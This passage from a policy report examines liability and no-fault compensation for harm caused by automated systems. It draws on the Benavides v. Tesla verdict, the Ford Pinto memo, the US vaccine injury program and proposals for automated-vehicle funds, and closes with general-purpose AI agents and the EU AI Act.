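McGee admitted that driving safely was his job. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the crash (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but sent the design and warning claims to trial.

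Tesla won the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault in first lawsuit*). The driver in that case had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party, who had no control over how the car was used.

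#### The verdict

The plaintiffs proposed three alternatives: software that blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber objects that the automatic braking would cause more braking for imaginary dangers and more rear-end crashes, a trade-off the invented fleet also faces. This objection does not apply to the other two alternatives.

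In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It assessed the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by Wood Smith Henning & Berman, a law firm that defends companies, the punitive claim depended on whether Tesla's public statements had overstated what Autopilot could safely do.

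Under the EU directive, a court that found the car defective could have made Tesla pay all of the victims' compensable losses, because McGee's conduct would not reduce their claim. The directive's preamble also treats a user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for such losses, so the total award would probably have been lower.

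#### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief from the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia in support of the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

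Part of the dispute is about whether meeting standards should protect a maker from punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system met all industry and regulatory standards and Tesla had warned drivers against misuse. The Chamber argues that the same reasoning applies here.

The size of the punitive award is also in dispute. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, which is $387 million if the court counts the full $129 million but $127.7 million if it counts only Tesla's share. If the appeals court uses Tesla's share, it must cut the punitive award by about $72 million, even if it agrees that Tesla deserved punishment.

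Electrek also reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for deliberate violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that it had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems failed in March 2026.

The verdict does not show that the maker of a driverless car would lose a similar case. But if a jury did find such a car defective, there would be no driver to assign two-thirds of the fault to.

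### Should following the rules protect the maker?

Juries see one victim at a time, so a jury that hears about the woman might conclude that the fleet brakes too readily, while another that hears about a dead pedestrian might conclude that it does not brake readily enough. The maker could then lose under either setting, although one clearly kills fewer people. A regulator can consider everyone on the road before anyone is hurt. The Chamber adds that juries judge old designs with hindsight, and that engineers and safety regulators should oversee reasonable design choices.

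Liability can even make the more dangerous setting cheaper for the maker if it pays for only some of the deaths. Suppose each successful claim costs the maker $5 million, and juries hold it liable for deaths caused by false alarms but not for the deaths of pedestrians who step out without looking. Ready braking then costs $10 million a year and less ready braking only $5 million, although less ready braking kills one more person. If the maker had to pay for every death, ready braking would cost $15 million a year and less ready braking $20 million, so the safer setting would be cheaper even without a compliance defense.

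The Chamber also warns that large verdicts act as an "innovation tax". At the government's value of $14.2 million a life, paying for all three deaths would cost the fleet about 8.5 cents a mile. Average human drivers would cause deaths worth 14.2 cents a mile, but they pay only when they are at fault, and often no more than their insurance covers. Because human drivers do not pay for all the harm they cause, their rides might be cheaper, and some passengers might choose them for that reason. This is a better reason to treat the two kinds of driving alike, perhaps by extending insurer-first payment to ordinary cars, than to leave the fleet's victims unpaid.

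Rules are also a poor measure of what a maker could have done. Regulators write minimum standards and often depend on the maker for evidence. If a $400 sensor became available a year after approval, a maker fully protected from liability would have little financial reason to install it before the rule changed. Lawsuits can reveal facts that a regulator never saw, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents.

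These arguments support protecting the maker from punishment more than from paying compensation. A maker that gave the regulator honest evidence, followed the rules and fixed new problems promptly does not deserve punitive damages. But the woman's family still has a loss, and the fleet's riders and owners still benefit from the risk that caused it. Custers and colleagues note that benefiting from an activity can itself be a ground for liability. The maker should lose its protection if it withheld evidence, because the regulator would then have approved something other than the real product.

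### The Pinto case and the danger of writing things down

A company that accepts some harm has another reason to worry about juries. In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns.

In 1978, the jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld that amount in 1981. Ford's crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable, and the appeals court listed improvements that would have cost between a few dollars and about $15 a car. The court condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

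#### What the memo calculated

"The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, corrects the popular story that Ford worked out in a secret memo that paying burned Pinto drivers would be cheaper than an $11 repair. The memo exists, and *Mother Jones* magazine made it famous in 1977, but it was about something else.

Two Ford employees wrote the memo in 1973, when the Pinto had already been on sale for more than two years. Ford sent it to NHTSA to oppose a proposed rule about fuel leaks when cars roll over. It did not deal with rear-end crashes, and it covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all makers, not only Pintos. The calculation was:

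| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The $200,000 was close to NHTSA's estimate of what a death cost society, not a forecast of what Ford would pay in court. Schwartz also found that the trial judge had kept the memo out of evidence, so the *Grimshaw* jury did not base its verdict on it.

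The memo's conclusion depended heavily on that value. The change would cost roughly $1 billion in 2025 prices. At today's official value of $14.2 million per death avoided, preventing the 180 deaths alone would be worth about $2.6 billion, so the same rule would easily pass a cost-benefit test.

None of this clears Ford of blame for the Pinto. The jury saw the crash tests and evidence that the car could have been improved cheaply. The appeals court also cited another company document, which recommended postponing fuel-tank protection until 1976 to save $20.9 million. The Pinto broke no federal standard for fuel leaks in rear-end crashes because none applied yet, which shows that compliance can prove little when the rules have a gap.

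#### Should a company record the deaths it expects?

Companies could wrongly conclude from the case that they should stop estimating how many people their products will kill. In "Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?" (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service judged such estimates in hypothetical cases. Participants did not reward companies for analyzing a risk before accepting it. They also tended to award more in punitive damages when a company had put a higher value on each life, although a higher value leads a company to spend more on safety. The cases were brief and lacked a real trial's evidence and deliberation, but a company's lawyer would still take the results seriously.

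The invented fleet's decision record could be used against its operator in the same way. It states that the operator expected three deaths a year and rejected a $1,000 sensor because each death avoided would cost $20 million. A lawyer could read that to a jury while showing them a photograph of the dead woman. An operator that never did the calculation would have no such statement to explain, but it also wouldn't know which braking setting kills fewer people.

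The law can discourage companies from staying ignorant of the harm their systems may cause. A regulator can refuse to permit any fleet without a written estimate of the harm. Under the EU's disclosure rules, a court can also require a company to compile evidence that does not yet exist as a document, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

Legislators could also bar punitive damages based solely on an honest estimate that the company gave the regulator before the crash. The family could still use the estimate to prove a defect and claim compensation, and could seek punitive damages if the company had hidden a danger or refused a cheap repair. An operator that left the $400 sensor out of its record would get no protection, because the regulator would have had no chance to require the sensor.

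## How do no-fault schemes work, and would one suit autonomous systems?

A woman died when one of the invented fleet's cars braked for a plastic sheet. Her family would probably receive nothing under American liability law, because nobody was careless and no available design would have prevented the crash. A no-fault scheme would pay them without requiring proof of carelessness or of a safer design. Governments have run such schemes for injured workers for more than a century, and the United States has run one for people injured by vaccines since 1988.

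Designers of a no-fault scheme must decide which injuries it covers, what claimants must prove about the cause, how much it pays, who funds it and whether claimants may still sue. These choices affect one another. A scheme that pays little and forbids lawsuits mainly protects companies, but companies have little reason to support one that pays generously and still lets people sue.

### The American vaccine program

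Vaccination is the closest existing parallel to permitting a fleet of autonomous systems. Health officials recommend vaccines for nearly every child, knowing that a few will have serious reactions but not which ones. Vaccination also protects the people around each child, so an injured child has borne a risk partly for the benefit of others.

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after a wave of lawsuits over an early whooping cough vaccine. Manufacturers were leaving the market, which threatened the vaccine supply, and most of the people who sued them lost. Congress limited the manufacturers' liability and gave injured people an easier way to get paid. The law professor Dorit Reiss gives this background in *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*, a commentary published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota.

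A claimant files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the vaccine manufacturer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), government medical staff review the records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the Secretary. A special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, then decides the claim.

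The program covers 16 types of vaccine. For each one, an official Vaccine Injury Table lists certain injuries and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Other claimants must offer a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and evidence that the timing fits. Neither group has to show that anyone was at fault.

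Presuming causation means paying some people whom the vaccine did not injure. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine was the cause, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), a monthly report from the federal agency that helps run the program. Causation would usually be easier to establish for automated cars, since a collision leaves logs and wreckage. A table could still help with injuries that are hard to verify, for example by presuming that a false alarm caused any neck injury a doctor recorded within three days of a rear-end collision above a certain speed.

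The program pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The award for a death is a flat $250,000. Special masters cannot award punitive damages. The program also pays claimants' lawyers, usually even when the claim fails, and forbids them to charge their clients anything more.

A tax of $0.75 on each dose funds the awards. Between 2006 and 2024, manufacturers distributed about 5.65 billion doses, or 297 million a year, on which the tax would raise about $223 million a year. The program spent $207 million on awards and lawyers in the 2025 fiscal year, so the tax roughly matches the cost. Congress pays separately for the special masters, government lawyers and medical reviewers.

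#### Claims and awards

By August 1, 2026, the program had decided 26,670 petitions, compensating 13,310 and dismissing 13,360. More than 4,300 of the dismissals came in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, after special masters had rejected, in a series of test cases, the theory that vaccines cause autism. Most claimants now succeed. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counts 1,713 decisions between June 2024 and November 2025, about 85% of which led to compensation. The government conceded 592 of those claims.

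For petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, the program compensated 11,050 people, or about two for every million doses. (HRSA rounds this to one, but its own counts give 1.96.)

The program has spent about $5.7 billion since it began, including $650 million on claimants' lawyers. The lawyers' share of yearly spending rose from 9% in 2015 to 31% in 2025, while the average award fell from about $402,000 to $138,000. Flu vaccines now account for most petitions, and many claimants are adults. In 2017 the government added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the table. Smaller claims probably need almost as much legal work as larger ones, which would explain why the lawyers' share has grown. A fund for automated vehicles would face the same problem, because most crash injuries are minor. It could reduce legal costs by paying standard amounts for common injuries without a hearing.

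#### Delays and departures

Congress wanted special masters to decide each claim within 240 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) cites a 2014 government audit that found petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or three and a half excluding the autism claims. The average is now two to three years.

The law allows only eight special masters. In fiscal year 2025 they decided about 1,300 petitions and still had more than 3,400 pending. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take over two and a half years even if nobody filed another petition, and filings have risen by 62% in ten years.

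A claimant who has waited 240 days without a decision may withdraw and sue the manufacturer. In 2022, hundreds of people sued Merck over Gardasil, its HPV vaccine, most of them after going through the program. One lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions. In one of those cases, the chief special master refused to pay the lawyer because it was clear from the petition that it was a formality before a lawsuit, and because the claimant's symptoms had begun before the vaccination. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that people who had filed with the program too late could not sue Merck either.

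Letting people leave a slow program is fair to them, but it brings back the lawsuits the program was meant to replace. A legislature that creates a similar fund for vehicles should therefore let the number of people deciding claims rise with the number of claims.

#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Secretary can add injuries to the table or remove them by regulation, which makes the scheme vulnerable to politics. In January 2021, the outgoing Trump administration issued a rule to remove shoulder injuries, and the next administration withdrew the rule. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group, became Secretary in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, some news reports have speculated that Kennedy may try to add autism, although opponents could challenge this in court.

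The tax could not pay for a change of that size. If adding a common condition led to 10,000 more successful claims a year at the recent average of $138,000, awards would rise by $1.4 billion, over six times what the tax raises. Unless the tax increased, people with real vaccine injuries would be competing with the new claimants for the same money.

Coverage also depends on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which must recommend a new vaccine for routine use in children or pregnant women before the program can add it. In January 2026, the CDC dropped its universal recommendations for several vaccines, including those for flu and rotavirus. A court blocked key parts of the changes in March, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, an October Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. In its *Request for Information* (2026), published in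 August, HHS asked whether the categories of recommendation should change and what legal consequences would follow. In October, Health Secretary Kennedy began a department-wide effort to document health problems that people report after vaccination.

A bill from Representatives Lloyd Doggett and Lloyd Smucker would address older complaints. It would add special masters, raise the $250,000 limits, give people five years to file instead of three, and include COVID-19 vaccines, which a separate program now covers. Earlier bills with similar aims have failed.

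A table of injuries from automated vehicles would face the same pressure from companies that wanted it shorter and claimants' lawyers who wanted it longer. The legislature could require an independent panel to publish its evidence before anyone changed the table, and could tie the levy to the expected cost of claims.

### Workers' compensation and New Zealand

Under workers' compensation, employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were at fault, and workers generally give up the right to sue them. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) presents this system as the model for automated vehicles, arguing that it promotes safety and compensates people better than lawsuits would.

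Research on safety gives that argument some support. The economists Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that American workplace death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. One likely reason is that insurers base a large employer's premiums on that employer's own claims. But the economist Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose after states replaced negligence suits with workers' compensation in the early 20th century. Fishback suggested that mine owners found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to supervise miners scattered underground. A levy improves safety only if preventing accidents costs the company less than paying for them.

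Workers' compensation does less well at making up for losses. It typically pays for medical care and about two-thirds of lost wages, but not for pain and suffering. The US workplace safety agency reported in *Adding Inequality to Injury* (2015) that workers' compensation covered only about a fifth of the medical costs and lost wages from work injuries and illnesses, partly because many workers never file a claim.

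No-fault payment can be much cheaper to administer than lawsuits. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1986 RAND study in which people injured in car crashes received 52% of the money spent on their lawsuits. A 1991 RAND study estimated that a pure no-fault system would spend about 7% of its money on overheads. Both figures are old, and a scheme with lower overheads can still be expensive. The no-fault car insurance that some American states require has cost more than its supporters expected, largely because insurers did not control medical bills.

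New Zealand has taken no-fault cover further than any American state. Since 1974, its public scheme has covered almost all accidental injuries, including those on the road, at work, at home or during medical treatment. People it covers cannot sue for compensation, although courts can still award punitive damages in rare cases. The scheme usually replaces 80% of lost earnings, up to a limit. Employers, workers and vehicle owners fund it through levies, and taxpayers fund cover for people without jobs.

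A scheme this broad avoids disputes over whether a driver or a machine caused a crash, because the injured person receives the same payment either way. But it treats illness differently from injury. A person who loses a leg in a crash can receive most of their former earnings for years, while someone who loses a leg to diabetes generally has to rely on ordinary welfare payments.

The legal scholar Craig Brown found in 1985 that New Zealand's roads had not become more dangerous after the country abolished injury lawsuits. Fuel shortages and lower speed limits reduced crashes at about the same time, so his finding is weak evidence. In studies of American no-fault car insurance, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that limiting drivers' liability increased road deaths, while David Loughran found no such effect in a 2001 RAND study.

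These road studies are weak evidence about manufacturers. Drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes even if nobody can sue them, because they could be hurt themselves. The engineers who set a fleet's brakes are not in the car, so their position is closer to that of employers, who control a danger that mostly falls on other people. Workers' compensation is therefore the better guide.

### Proposals for automated vehicles

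Under Abraham and Rabin's proposal, "Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility", makers of highly automated vehicles would finance a national fund to pay for injuries that arise from operating those vehicles. The proposal covers only vehicles that can drive without a human ready to take over, so it excludes cars that sometimes hand control back to a driver. Lawsuits against makers over these injuries would mostly end, even when a defect was obvious.

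In *Navigating the future*, published by the Brookings Institution, Totaro and Raso (2025) propose a more loosely defined federal fund, which companies could choose to join. Australia's transport ministers instead agreed in 2019 that the country's existing injury insurance schemes should cover crashes caused by automated driving. The National Transport Commission explains the decision in *Motor accident injury insurance and automated vehicles* (2019).

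| | Abraham and Rabin | Totaro and Raso | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders, with a choice of rules for people in ordinary cars | People injured by automated vehicles whose makers take part | Anyone the local scheme would cover if a human had been driving |
| Size of awards | Medical costs, up to $1 million in lost wages, up to $500,000 for lasting injuries and up to $1 million for a death | Undecided | The same as after a crash with a human driver |
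| Funding | Levy on makers | Makers, perhaps by the mile, and possibly the government | Existing premiums, with insurers recovering money from whoever was at fault |
| Lawsuits against makers | Only for punitive damages | Still possible for people who do not use the fund | Depends on the state or territory |

#### Who would be left out?

Abraham and Rabin's fund would start only when highly automated vehicles made up 25% of all registered vehicles. The United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles, so more than 70 million would have to be highly automated. Abraham and Rabin cite a forecast that the share would reach 24.8% by 2045 on conservative assumptions and 87.2% on optimistic ones. People injured before the fund started would rely on ordinary liability law. The delay makes sense for a large new agency, but the first people injured by a new technology have as good a claim to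 compensation as those injured later. An insurer-first rule like Britain's can apply from the first automated vehicle on the road.

The woman's family would also have to wait for a decision about crashes between automated and ordinary cars. Abraham and Rabin discuss several possible rules. The law could leave people in ordinary cars to sue, in which case her family would probably get nothing. It could let them claim from the makers' fund, which would give makers the strongest reason to prevent such crashes. Or it could require owners of ordinary cars to insure themselves against injury by automated ones, so the people endangered by a false alarm would pay for their own protection.

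One objection to opening the fund to everyone in ordinary cars is that it would pay some drunk or reckless drivers. Abraham and Rabin suggest excluding drivers whose egregious carelessness caused the crash when the automated car played only a minimal part. They would also exclude pedestrians who stepped directly in front of a car. Either exclusion could leave out many people if officials read it broadly. If the pedestrian whom the invented fleet kills each year had stepped out without looking, the family might receive nothing, and fund staff would be arguing about fault again.

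The proposal also excludes injuries caused by an owner's carelessness. If the operator's mechanic ignored a broken sensor, and the fund proved that the operator was careless, the family would have to sue the operator. It would be simpler for the fund to pay the family and then recover the money from the operator.

#### Should companies be able to choose?

Under Totaro and Raso's proposal, a company that didn't join the fund would face ordinary lawsuits. They hope the fund would encourage investment, since fear of unpredictable lawsuits could delay a technology that saves many lives. The risk is that the most dangerous companies would be the keenest to join. Abraham and Rabin rejected a voluntary phase for their own scheme because a maker facing many lawsuits over a bad design could join to save money instead of fixing the design.

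Totaro and Raso would exclude makers from the fund if they commit fraud or deliberately violate safety standards. This protects honest companies, but it could leave victims of the excluded companies with no option but to sue. A fund could instead pay those victims and then recover the full cost, plus a penalty, from the company.

Maurice Schellekens also considers replacing lawsuits with no-fault payments in "No-fault compensation schemes for self-driving vehicles" (2018). Victims would not have to prove a defect in complicated software, but the scheme would need another way to keep makers interested in safety once victims no longer sue them.

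#### Australia's choice

Australia's states and territories each run their own injury insurance for road crashes, and some schemes pay only if a driver was at fault. A person hit by a car with no driver could therefore have got nothing. The National Transport Commission considered six responses:

- leave the law as it was;
- exclude crashes caused by automated driving from the existing schemes;
- extend the existing schemes to cover them;
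- create a separate scheme for automated vehicles;
- set national minimum benchmarks;
- let one private insurer cover every liability for a vehicle.

Almost everyone consulted supported extending the existing schemes. The agreed principle is that nobody should be "better or worse off" because a machine was driving instead of a human. Abraham and Rabin's fund would break this principle. A pedestrian hit by an automated car could receive $1 million for lost wages without proving fault, while one with the same injuries from a human driver might get nothing. Equal treatment is fairer to the two pedestrians, but it also means that any gaps in a local scheme would apply to people injured by automated cars.

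Extending the schemes could make ordinary motorists pay for faulty software through their premiums. To prevent this, insurers would recover the money from whoever was at fault. They would have to prove fault, so the dispute would continue without the injured person, and they would recover nothing when a careful maker's car kills someone. An alternative is a compulsory pool, funded in advance by the companies that could cause such crashes. The consulting firm PwC thought this might have ranked as the best option if the Commission had assessed it separately. But somebody would have to decide how much each company should contribute.

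### A levy for the invented fleet

Suppose a fund covers the invented fleet on its ready setting. The fleet kills three people a year, and assume that it also injures 200. If the fund pays an average of $5 million for a death and $100,000 for an injury, the yearly cost is

3 × $5 million + 200 × $100,000 = $35 million.

Spread over 500 million miles, the payments come to 7 cents a mile, or 35 cents for a five-mile ride. If overheads took 7% of spending, the levy would have to be about 7.5 cents a mile. Making the same payments through lawsuits, with victims receiving only 52% of the money, would cost about 13.5 cents a mile.

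The levy depends heavily on the assumptions. With Abraham and Rabin's maximum of $1 million for a death, it would fall to 4.6 cents before overheads, and with the vaccine program's $250,000, to about 4.2 cents. If the fleet injured people as often as Waymo's cars have had injury crashes, it would injure about 335 people a year, and the levy would be 9.7 cents.

How a fund divides its cost among companies also matters. Abraham and Rabin would begin by charging makers according to their market share. If market share were measured by number of vehicles, robotaxi companies would pay too little, because a car in the invented fleet drives about four times as far in a year as a private car and so has about four times as many chances to hit someone. Charging by the mile, which Totaro and Raso suggest as one possibility, would avoid this.

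### Charging each maker for its own record

The vaccine program charges the same tax on every dose, regardless of the vaccine's safety record. From 2006 to 2024, it compensated about 3 people per million doses of flu vaccine and 0.1 per million doses of the vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis. Many of the flu claims probably involve the way someone gave the injection, so the difference does not show that flu vaccine is a worse product. But a manufacturer that made either vaccine safer would still pay the same tax, so the program leaves safety almost entirely to regulators.

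A flat levy on automated vehicles would have the same weakness. Suppose the hypothetical fleet has a rival that drives the same distance but kills 5 people and injures 300, at a cost of $55 million. Together they cost the fund $90 million. At a flat rate each pays $45 million, so the safer company pays $10 million of its rival's costs every year.

If each company instead paid according to its own record, the hypothetical fleet would pay $35 million and its rival $55 million. Abraham and Rabin want to charge this way once there is enough data. They argue that makers would then compare the cost of each improvement with the cost of the injuries it prevents. Charging owners would work less well, because the levy would influence makers only if buyers compared levies between models and makers noticed the effect on sales.

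Even this levy may be too low to persuade a company to install worthwhile safety equipment. The $400 sensor costs the fleet $4 million a year, but the half a death it prevents reduces the levy by only $2.5 million. A company that considered only money would leave it out, although it passes the ordinary cost-benefit test. The levy falls short because compensation is meant to replace what a family has lost, which is less than what people will pay to avoid dying.

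A fund could fix this by charging the maker the government's value of $14.2 million for each death while still paying the family $5 million. The sensor would then save the company $7.1 million a year, and the fund could spend the surplus on road safety. But the levy would rise to 12.5 cents a mile, and some passengers might switch to cheaper rides with human drivers, who are more dangerous. The regulator could avoid that side effect by requiring the sensor. The higher charge makes more sense for improvements the regulator doesn't know about.

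#### When the record is mostly luck

Deaths are too rare for one year's count to be a sound basis for the levy. A fleet a tenth the size of the invented one would average 0.3 deaths and 20 injuries a year. In about three years out of four it would have no deaths and pay only for injuries, with a levy of around 4 cents a mile. A single death would raise the levy to 14 cents, even if the cars were no more dangerous than before.

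Insurers deal with this by combining a company's own record with the industry average:

levy = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × industry average.

Z is the weight given to the company's own record. A traditional actuarial rule sets Z at √(n / 1,082), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of claims. The rule uses 1,082 because, when that many claims are expected, random variation will leave the actual count within 5% of the expected number nine times in ten.

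Suppose the industry average is 14 cents a mile, and a large fleet and a small fleet each have a record that works out to 7 cents. The table covers only injuries, because they are common enough to measure.

| Miles a year | Years of data | Injuries | Weight on own record | Levy per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1 | 200 | 43% | 11.0 cents |
| 500 million | 5 | 1,000 | 96% | 7.3 cents |
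| 50 million | 1 | 20 | 14% | 13.0 cents |
| 50 million | 5 | 100 | 30% | 11.9 cents |

The small fleet is just as safe as the large one, but after five years its discount is only 15%. A small, dangerous fleet would similarly be undercharged. The levy therefore gives the weakest incentive to new companies, whose cars have the least experience, and a regulator has to control those companies mainly through permit conditions. Using more years of data would enlarge the sample, but the older injuries would reflect software the cars no longer run.

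### Would a fund hide dangerous faults?

Lawsuits can uncover evidence that a company has withheld, such as the missing crash data in *Benavides*. A no-fault fund could have paid the victims without anyone looking for that data. Totaro and Raso acknowledge that courts would also have fewer chances under such a scheme to work out what reasonable care requires of an automated vehicle.

A fund can also reveal patterns that would otherwise stay hidden because companies often settle lawsuits in private. Every month, the vaccine program publishes the number of claims for each vaccine, including those it dismissed. Rizek (2025), in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, notes that the 1986 law also required a national system for reporting bad reactions. A vehicle fund could similarly publish every claim, sorted by maker, software version and type of crash,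 with names removed.

The fund would still need evidence from the maker. It could require the complete log of each crash within a few days and charge the maker a penalty if the log was missing. Abraham and Rabin would also keep lawsuits for punitive damages where state law allows them, so lawyers would still have a reason to investigate the worst conduct. A company that hid a lethal fault could then face a jury trial as well as a higher levy.

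With payment alone, the woman's family would not learn why she died. The vaccine program often settles claims without determining what caused the injury. The engineers, the operator and the regulator would still owe the family an explanation, and a separate safety investigation could provide it better than a claims office whose job is to pay quickly.

### Would it underpay the injured?

A fixed award can lose value as prices rise. Congress set the vaccine program's payment for a death at $250,000 in 1986 and has never raised it, although the payment would need to be roughly three times as large to buy the same things today. Indexing awards to wages or prices would prevent this.

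Another American program, which covers emergency products such as COVID-19 vaccines, has paid far fewer claimants. It had decided 8,004 claims by June 1, 2026, and paid 90 of them, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Some claims failed because people did not submit the required medical records, so the figure does not show that officials wrongly refused the rest. But removing the need to prove fault helps claimants little if nearly all of them fail to meet another requirement.

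Limits on awards are harder to judge, because a guaranteed payment can be worth more than a larger one that depends on winning a lawsuit. Suppose a successful lawsuit over the woman's death would bring $5 million, and the family would receive about $3.3 million after their lawyer kept a third. A guaranteed $1 million from Abraham and Rabin's fund would be worth more on average unless the lawsuit had at least a 30% chance of success. Her family has almost no chance of winning, so the fund would be much better for them. A family who could show that the maker had left out a $400 sensor that would have saved her might do better in court.

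The limit therefore reduces payments to people with strong cases and helps to pay people with weak ones. That is defensible, because two families can suffer the same loss when only one can prove a defect. But a maker that left out the sensor would pay less than it would in court, unless the fund charged the maker more than the family received.

Abraham and Rabin would let buyers of automated vehicles pay extra for higher limits, perhaps $10 million, which would also apply to other people their vehicles injured. A stranger's compensation would then depend on how much cover the car's owner had chosen. A higher limit for everyone would be fairer to bystanders. The fund could reduce the cost by paying large awards in instalments instead of as a lump sum.

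### Weapons and medical AI

In "War Torts" (2022), Crootof proposes that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. International law generally requires payment only for unlawful acts, so a family that loses its house to a lawful strike has no right to compensation. Crootof first developed the idea for autonomous weapons, but the later version covers all weapons, which avoids arguments over whether a human or a machine chose the target.

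It makes sense for the state that used the weapon to pay, rather than the manufacturer, because the state decides where and when to use it. But the military often holds most of the evidence, and the victims usually live in another country and cannot vote against the government that harmed them. An international body would have to decide their claims, and states that expect to fight wars have little reason to create one. A regulator can require a fleet operator to join a fund as a condition of its permit, but nobody can impose such a condition on a powerful state.

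Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argued in 2021 that AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation throughout health care, because it makes fault even harder to establish. A general scheme also removes the need to separate the software's mistake from the doctor's, but it still requires separating harm caused by treatment from harm caused by the disease the patient already had.

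Suppose an AI system misses tumors in patients who then die, and earlier treatment would have saved 40% of them. A scheme that requires families to prove the mistake more likely than not caused the death would pay none of them. Paying every family 40% of a full award would make the total match the harm the mistakes caused, even though no one could tell which patients would have lived.

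## Can the same approach work for general-purpose AI?

A system that looks for tumors does one job, and a hospital can count the tumors the system misses. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, may write software, answer a medical question and summarize a contract within the same hour. Companies also run these models as agents, which operate other software to carry out tasks without a person directing each step.

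### What the vehicle case relies on

A regulator could quantify the hypothetical fleet's harm because the fleet has four features that make harm measurable and controllable. General-purpose agents mostly lack these features, although some narrower AI tools have them.

| | Automated fleet | Tool that screens job applicants | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Driving in one city | Ranking applicants | Almost anything a user asks |
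| Human benchmark | Drivers on the same roads | Recruiters | Different for each task, and missing for some |
| Harm to count | Deaths and injuries | Qualified people rejected | Anything from bad advice to disasters that have never happened |
| Operator | One company | The employer | The developer, a business that builds on the model, or the user |

The approach works fairly well for the screening tool. If recruiters wrongly reject 500 of every 10,000 qualified applicants and the tool rejects 300, the tool has a positive risk balance. A regulator should still check whether the 300 come mostly from one group.

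Household robots are a harder case because their tasks are open-ended, even though the injuries they cause can be counted. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) give the example of a humanoid robot that fails to work out that a full glass of milk will slide off a tilted table. They conclude that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover the full range of risks.

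For agents, even a very low failure rate can be hard to accept. If a company checked a billion runs and found no break-ins, it could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate was below 3 in a billion. At ten billion runs a year, that would still allow up to 30 break-ins. The calculation also holds only if future runs resemble past ones, but each new model can do things the last one could not.

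### "Judged acceptable" in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates certain uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is "judged to be acceptable". The paragraph does not specify who makes this judgment or what standard applies. In practice, the provider judges first because it runs the risk management system.

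The paragraph does require providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those they cannot eliminate, and give the system's users information and, where appropriate, training. Read literally, the design requirement is stricter than ALARP because it does not mention cost. Separate rules govern vehicles, but if Article 9 applied to the invented fleet, the operator might have to fit even the $2,500 sensor. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* instead interprets acceptable residual risk in terms of reasonableness and ALARP, which would let providers consider cost.

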